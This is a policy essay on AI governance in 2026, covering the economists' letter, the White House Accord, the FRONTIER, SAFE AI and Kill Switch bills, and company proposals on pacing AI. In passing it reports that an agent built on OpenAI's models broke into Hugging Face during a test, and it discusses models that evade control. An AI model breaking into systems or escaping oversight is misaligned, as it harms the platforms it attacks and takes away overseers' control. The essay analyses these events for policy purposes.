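In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a public letter calling for urgent preparation for AI's effects on the economy. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The letter has four sentences, most of which Associated Press (2026) quotes. The signatories think AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They mention major gains in living standards, and the only risk they name is "large-scale job displacement". They don't mention extinction. They close by calling for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

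The signatories agree that preparation is urgent, but they may disagree about AI's effects. Daron Acemoglu signed even though he had estimated that AI would add only 0.66% to productivity over ten years. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

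Some signatories also have a commercial interest. Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action* names OpenAI's finance chief and an Anthropic co-founder among them, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the chief economists of both companies signed too. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic at the time. These people know a lot about what AI can do, but their employers benefit if investors believe it will transform the economy.

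In the same month, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a different statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The economists had instead asked for help with the consequences of rapid progress.

### From exports to audits at the White House

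The Trump administration began 2026 treating AI mainly as an economic opportunity. At a summit in India in February, its delegation promoted American exports and rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In March, the administration asked Congress to protect children, prevent a surge in electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That list does not include mass unemployment or loss of control over AI.

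Hacking changed the administration's approach. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine *frontier models*, the most capable AI models, before their release. The scheme's rules were confidential, and in September a coalition of campaigners asked Trump to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Meanwhile, an agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's tests.

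By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were calling for slower development. Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

Two weeks later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the four layers of protection they agreed to:

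- controls that watch models for cyber, biological and chemical threats and stop them gaining access they shouldn't have;
- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of the company's board that oversees both.

In December, the companies and the administration set two deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company should have its internal team and auditor in place by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and its board committee should have met to review compliance.

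The Accord addresses weapons, hacking and loss of control, but it has no legal force. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop.

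The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could ease the race between them. But competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back, since such agreements can raise prices for customers. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination on the pace of development. Competition law may therefore hinder cooperation on safety unless Congress writes an exception.

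Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has until about the start of February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its subjects include cybersecurity, infrastructure, biosecurity, civil liberties and the consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Jobs are not among the subjects it lists, although Trump, like the economists, has said AI could be a bigger transformation than the Industrial Revolution.

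### How Congress separated safety from jobs

Congress briefly had one proposal that covered both sets of concerns. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes its separate parts on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Trahan said the draft protected workers and held the most powerful systems accountable (Roll Call, 2026).

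In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. They would have given up a lot, because they had begun regulating first. California's law on safety plans and incident reports took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, was among the critics of the draft's limits on state law.

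The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its drafters divided it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, while the safety rules for frontier models went to another committee as the FRONTIER Act. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The split may help some of the bills pass, but it means no committee has to compare the value of retraining workers with that of preventing a catastrophe.

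By December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the Accord and some more far-reaching proposals.

| Measure | Main harm it addresses | What it gives up |
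|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Weapons, hacking and loss of control | Legal force |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic incidents | Binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Release of dangerous models | Quick releases, because each model needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models, including those in use only inside companies, and runaway self-improvement | Some speed of progress |
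| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that are already out of control | Most prevention |
| Ban on superintelligence | Extinction and permanent loss of control | Any cures and growth that such AI would have brought |
| National AI Charter Act | Unsafe systems, corporate power and workers' weak bargaining position | Companies' freedom to enter the market and combine businesses |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Early testing matters because a model can do damage, or help build its successor, before anyone outside the company sees it. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the act, stresses that it gives companies clear rules and leaves room for states to add safeguards, according to the Office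 of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Hashim and colleagues stress delay more than any other weakness. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other rules would start only after 18 months. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period. AI models can now complete tasks that take a human about a week, and by then they would be able to complete tasks that take about 32 weeks.

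The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a test (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

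Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, with long prison terms for executives who break it. Regulators would have to decide when broad improvements in ability become illegal. That is difficult because computers already exceed people at many separate tasks, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes. In terms of Jones's growth model, a permanent ban makes sense if the risk will always exceed the cutoff. If safety research could bring the risk below the cutoff, a ban that Congress could lift would be better.

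### A cost-benefit test for catastrophe

The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains an explicit rule for weighing AI's benefits against its dangers. Independent assessors would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate, which they are if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

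Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone. If assessors count only the 340 million Americans and value each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $34 billion, so the model passes. At 1 in 50,000, the expected loss is $68 billion and the model fails. It also fails at the lower risk if assessors count all eight billion people in the world, because the expected loss is then $800 billion. The result depends on whose lives are counted and on a tiny probability that nobody knows how to measure.

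The test also adds up benefits regardless of who receives them. A model could pass even if its owners took the whole $50 billion and everyone else received only the risk. A legislator who objects to that would have to require some sharing of the gains, or give more weight to benefits that reach poorer people.

The bill's definition of catastrophe includes harms far smaller than extinction. It covers any single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys over $1 billion of property, through weapons, autonomous crime or a model that evades control. It would not cover the loss of a million jobs or a gradual loss of human influence, because neither comes from one such incident.

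Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face these assessments. Obernolte argues that such thresholds spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). However, a company could spend $20 billion on a dangerous system, sell nothing and avoid the assessments. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would be a problem if better methods made dangerous models cheaper to build. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan has since added disclosure and audit rules to the bill for AI that helps to build its successors, and Obernolte has not signed on.

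### Smaller measures for workers

Most proposals on jobs aim to measure the problem or retrain people. Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, also backs a bill to study AI's effect on workers and fund job training, according to Capitol Releases. The bill's supporters cite an MIT estimate that AI could replace nearly 12% of the workforce, but that figure appears to measure exposure to AI rather than expected job losses.

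The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI and jobs left unfilled because of it. Reporting the unfilled jobs would help close the biggest gap in today's layoff counts. The main burden would be paperwork, and companies would still have to decide how much of each cut to attribute to AI.

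Taxation would do more to move money from owners to workers, but it would slow automation. Sanders proposed a robot tax in a Senate committee report in October 2025. None of the three main bills on frontier AI includes a similar measure, so Congress is considering large new powers over dangerous models but only fairly small changes to how the gains from safe models are distributed.

### Central banks and international bodies

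In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of the US central bank, plotted US output per person since the nineteenth century and several possible futures. In one, AI keeps incomes growing at their usual rate. In another, a benign singularity sends incomes almost straight up. In a third, machines destroy humanity and output falls to zero.

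Wynne and Derr saw little empirical evidence for giving much weight to either extreme. They thought it more reasonable to expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, leaving output per person a few thousand dollars higher in 2050. Setting both extremes aside is consistent, because both require very powerful AI. But doing so means forecasting that AI will remain an ordinary technology, so the chart can't help anyone decide what to do if it doesn't.

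Central banks have a practical reason to focus on the middle of the range of possible outcomes. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and changing interest rates won't make an AI system safer. In a May 2025 speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr considered incremental and transformative scenarios for the labour market. A central bank can use such scenarios to plan for unemployment or inflation, but it has no policy to adjust in response to an extinction scenario.

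The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has concentrated on inequality between countries. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti and colleagues estimated that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in rich countries as in low-income ones. The OECD's 2024 report *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives* includes greater inequality among ten priority risks, alongside misalignment, races between developers and concentrated power. The report doesn't put these risks on a common scale, so a government with a limited budget would still have to choose between them.

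In September, the G20 emphasised growth in *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which presents AI as a source of productivity, industrial revival and scientific progress, with implications for the workforce. G20 members also endorsed non-binding principles that discourage new regulatory agencies, although all three main bills in the US Congress would create a new regulator. Two months earlier, the UN Secretary-General had called for a global system of AI governance at a meeting in Geneva, according to Brookings (2026).

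### Europe and China

The European Union adopted binding AI rules before the United States did. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, treats software that selects job applicants or manages workers as high-risk. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these developers covers loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks. The law can protect workers from unfair hiring systems, but not from losing their jobs because an employer no longer needs them. Compliance costs money, and the law may delay access to new models.

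China's official language on AI has become more alarmed. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party theory journal Qiushi, describes signs that frontier models are escaping human constraints and raises the possibility that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. The essay doesn't limit what companies may build, so it is better evidence of what officials are willing to discuss than of what they will do.

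In July, China also declined to set a numerical target for new urban jobs over the next five years, as beSpacific notes. Uncertainty about AI could explain that, but so could a weak economy or a wish to avoid visibly missing a target.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of AI. Under their plan, limits on AI's intelligence would rise as safety techniques improved. They suggested measuring intelligence by *perplexity*, or how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower number means better prediction.

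Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with the company's own figures and an offer to cooperate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also encourage companies to improve their models through reinforcement learning (training by reward) instead of better text prediction. The exchange shows how hard it is to slow AI by agreement when nobody has a reliable measure of its capabilities.

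Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published a more detailed plan for legislation in the same week. It would let the government block unsafe models and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A 90-day wait would cut the pace of progress by a third if each generation now takes six months, but it would change nothing if companies already spend that time testing. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

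Both companies have money at stake. TechRadar notes that their valuations depend on expectations of further breakthroughs, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published the plan. Strict rules would delay new products, but they could also make the race less expensive and burden smaller rivals more, so the details of a proposal are more informative than a general call for regulation. In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and served the company's business interests. Amodei's later plan looks stricter, but the version the company lobbies for next year will be better evidence of its priorities.

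The companies have also made proposals about jobs and sharing the gains from AI. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists training grants and faster permits for AI infrastructure as suitable in any scenario, and reserves a tax on AI use and public funds with stakes in AI for scenarios with more disruption. The immediate measures would cost Anthropic little, and faster permits would help it, while the expensive measures would come later. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, though how much the fund would share depends on who pays for it.

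### Why institutions favour harms they can count

US agencies must normally show that the benefits of a major rule justify its costs. Under government guidance, they should discount future effects at 3% and 7% a year. At 7%, a harm in 50 years counts for about 3% of the same harm today, but a harm in ten years counts for about half. Discounting therefore does little to explain why agencies would neglect a catastrophe that many researchers think could happen within a decade or two.

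The probability is harder to estimate. An agency may have to defend its figures in court. For layoffs or cyberattacks it can point to past records, but for an AI catastrophe it would have to choose between estimates such as the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20%. The burden of proof also usually falls on the agency that wants to restrict a technology rather than the company that wants to release it. The FRONTIER Act's test would partly reverse this.

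Agencies can avoid estimating the probability of a catastrophe by working out how much a measure would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. The June draft of the Great American AI Act authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If 340 million American lives are valued at $10 million each, a year's funding would justify its cost by cutting the risk of extinction by one in 34 million.

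Rules against countable harms are also easier to enforce. An auditor can check whether a company reported a breach, but there is no accepted test for whether a model would one day seize control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law for basing its most important requirements on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. Legislators could make companies pay to develop those methods, but until the methods exist, companies may pass the audits without being safe.

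Under the rule of *precaution*, by contrast, governments should act against harms that could be serious and irreversible without waiting for full scientific certainty. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accepted this in principle in 2024, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he rejected a strong version of it, vetoing a bill that would have prohibited the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

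The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strict precaution forbids every option, since inaction carries risks too. Stopping AI could mean people die of diseases it would have cured. This is a good argument against applying precaution to every small danger. It is weaker against a temporary delay, because people can resume development later but can't reverse extinction.

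Elections add to the bias, because workers who lose their jobs can vote against the government, while nobody sees a catastrophe that a safety rule prevented. Even so, voters' concern has grown. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and in a November exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and want to act, but some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, as Lau and colleagues report.

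Under these pressures, American measures have advanced furthest on distinct incidents, such as cyberattacks, that have a date, a victim and a company to blame. Job displacement is measurable, but it results from hiring decisions across thousands of firms, so policymakers have mostly responded with studies and training. Laws address extinction risk mainly by covering smaller disasters that might have the same causes. That approach works if the smaller disasters come first and people learn from them, but not if the first serious loss of control leaves no chance to recover.

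### Policies that serve both aims, and policies that trade them off

Better information about AI can help governments manage both its existential risks and its economic effects at little cost. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems develop new models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Regulators could use the results as a warning of loss of control, and labour economists could use them as a sign that AI may soon be able to do much other skilled work.

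Slowing AI gives safety researchers more time and workers more time to retrain or retire, but it also delays the economic gains. If AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 10%, a one-year delay would leave incomes about 7% lower at every later date than without it. That loss would matter most to poorer people, if the growth would have reached them.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act combines the two aims more directly. AI companies would need a public charter, federal approval for high-risk systems, and board seats for a safety specialist and a union representative, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Workers could then use the leverage they still have to bargain over how companies use AI. The proposal would also separate AI developers from the owners of chips and data centres. That would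 reduce the power of the largest firms, but if it led more developers to compete, each might have less reason to be careful.

Other measures advance one aim but set back the other. Earlier in 2026, Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which would slow AI but also eliminate construction jobs. A tax on computing power could slow dangerous development and pay for a basic income, but a government that came to depend on the revenue would lose money whenever it restricted AI. The government could reduce this conflict by saving much of the revenue in a fund and paying for public services from other taxes.
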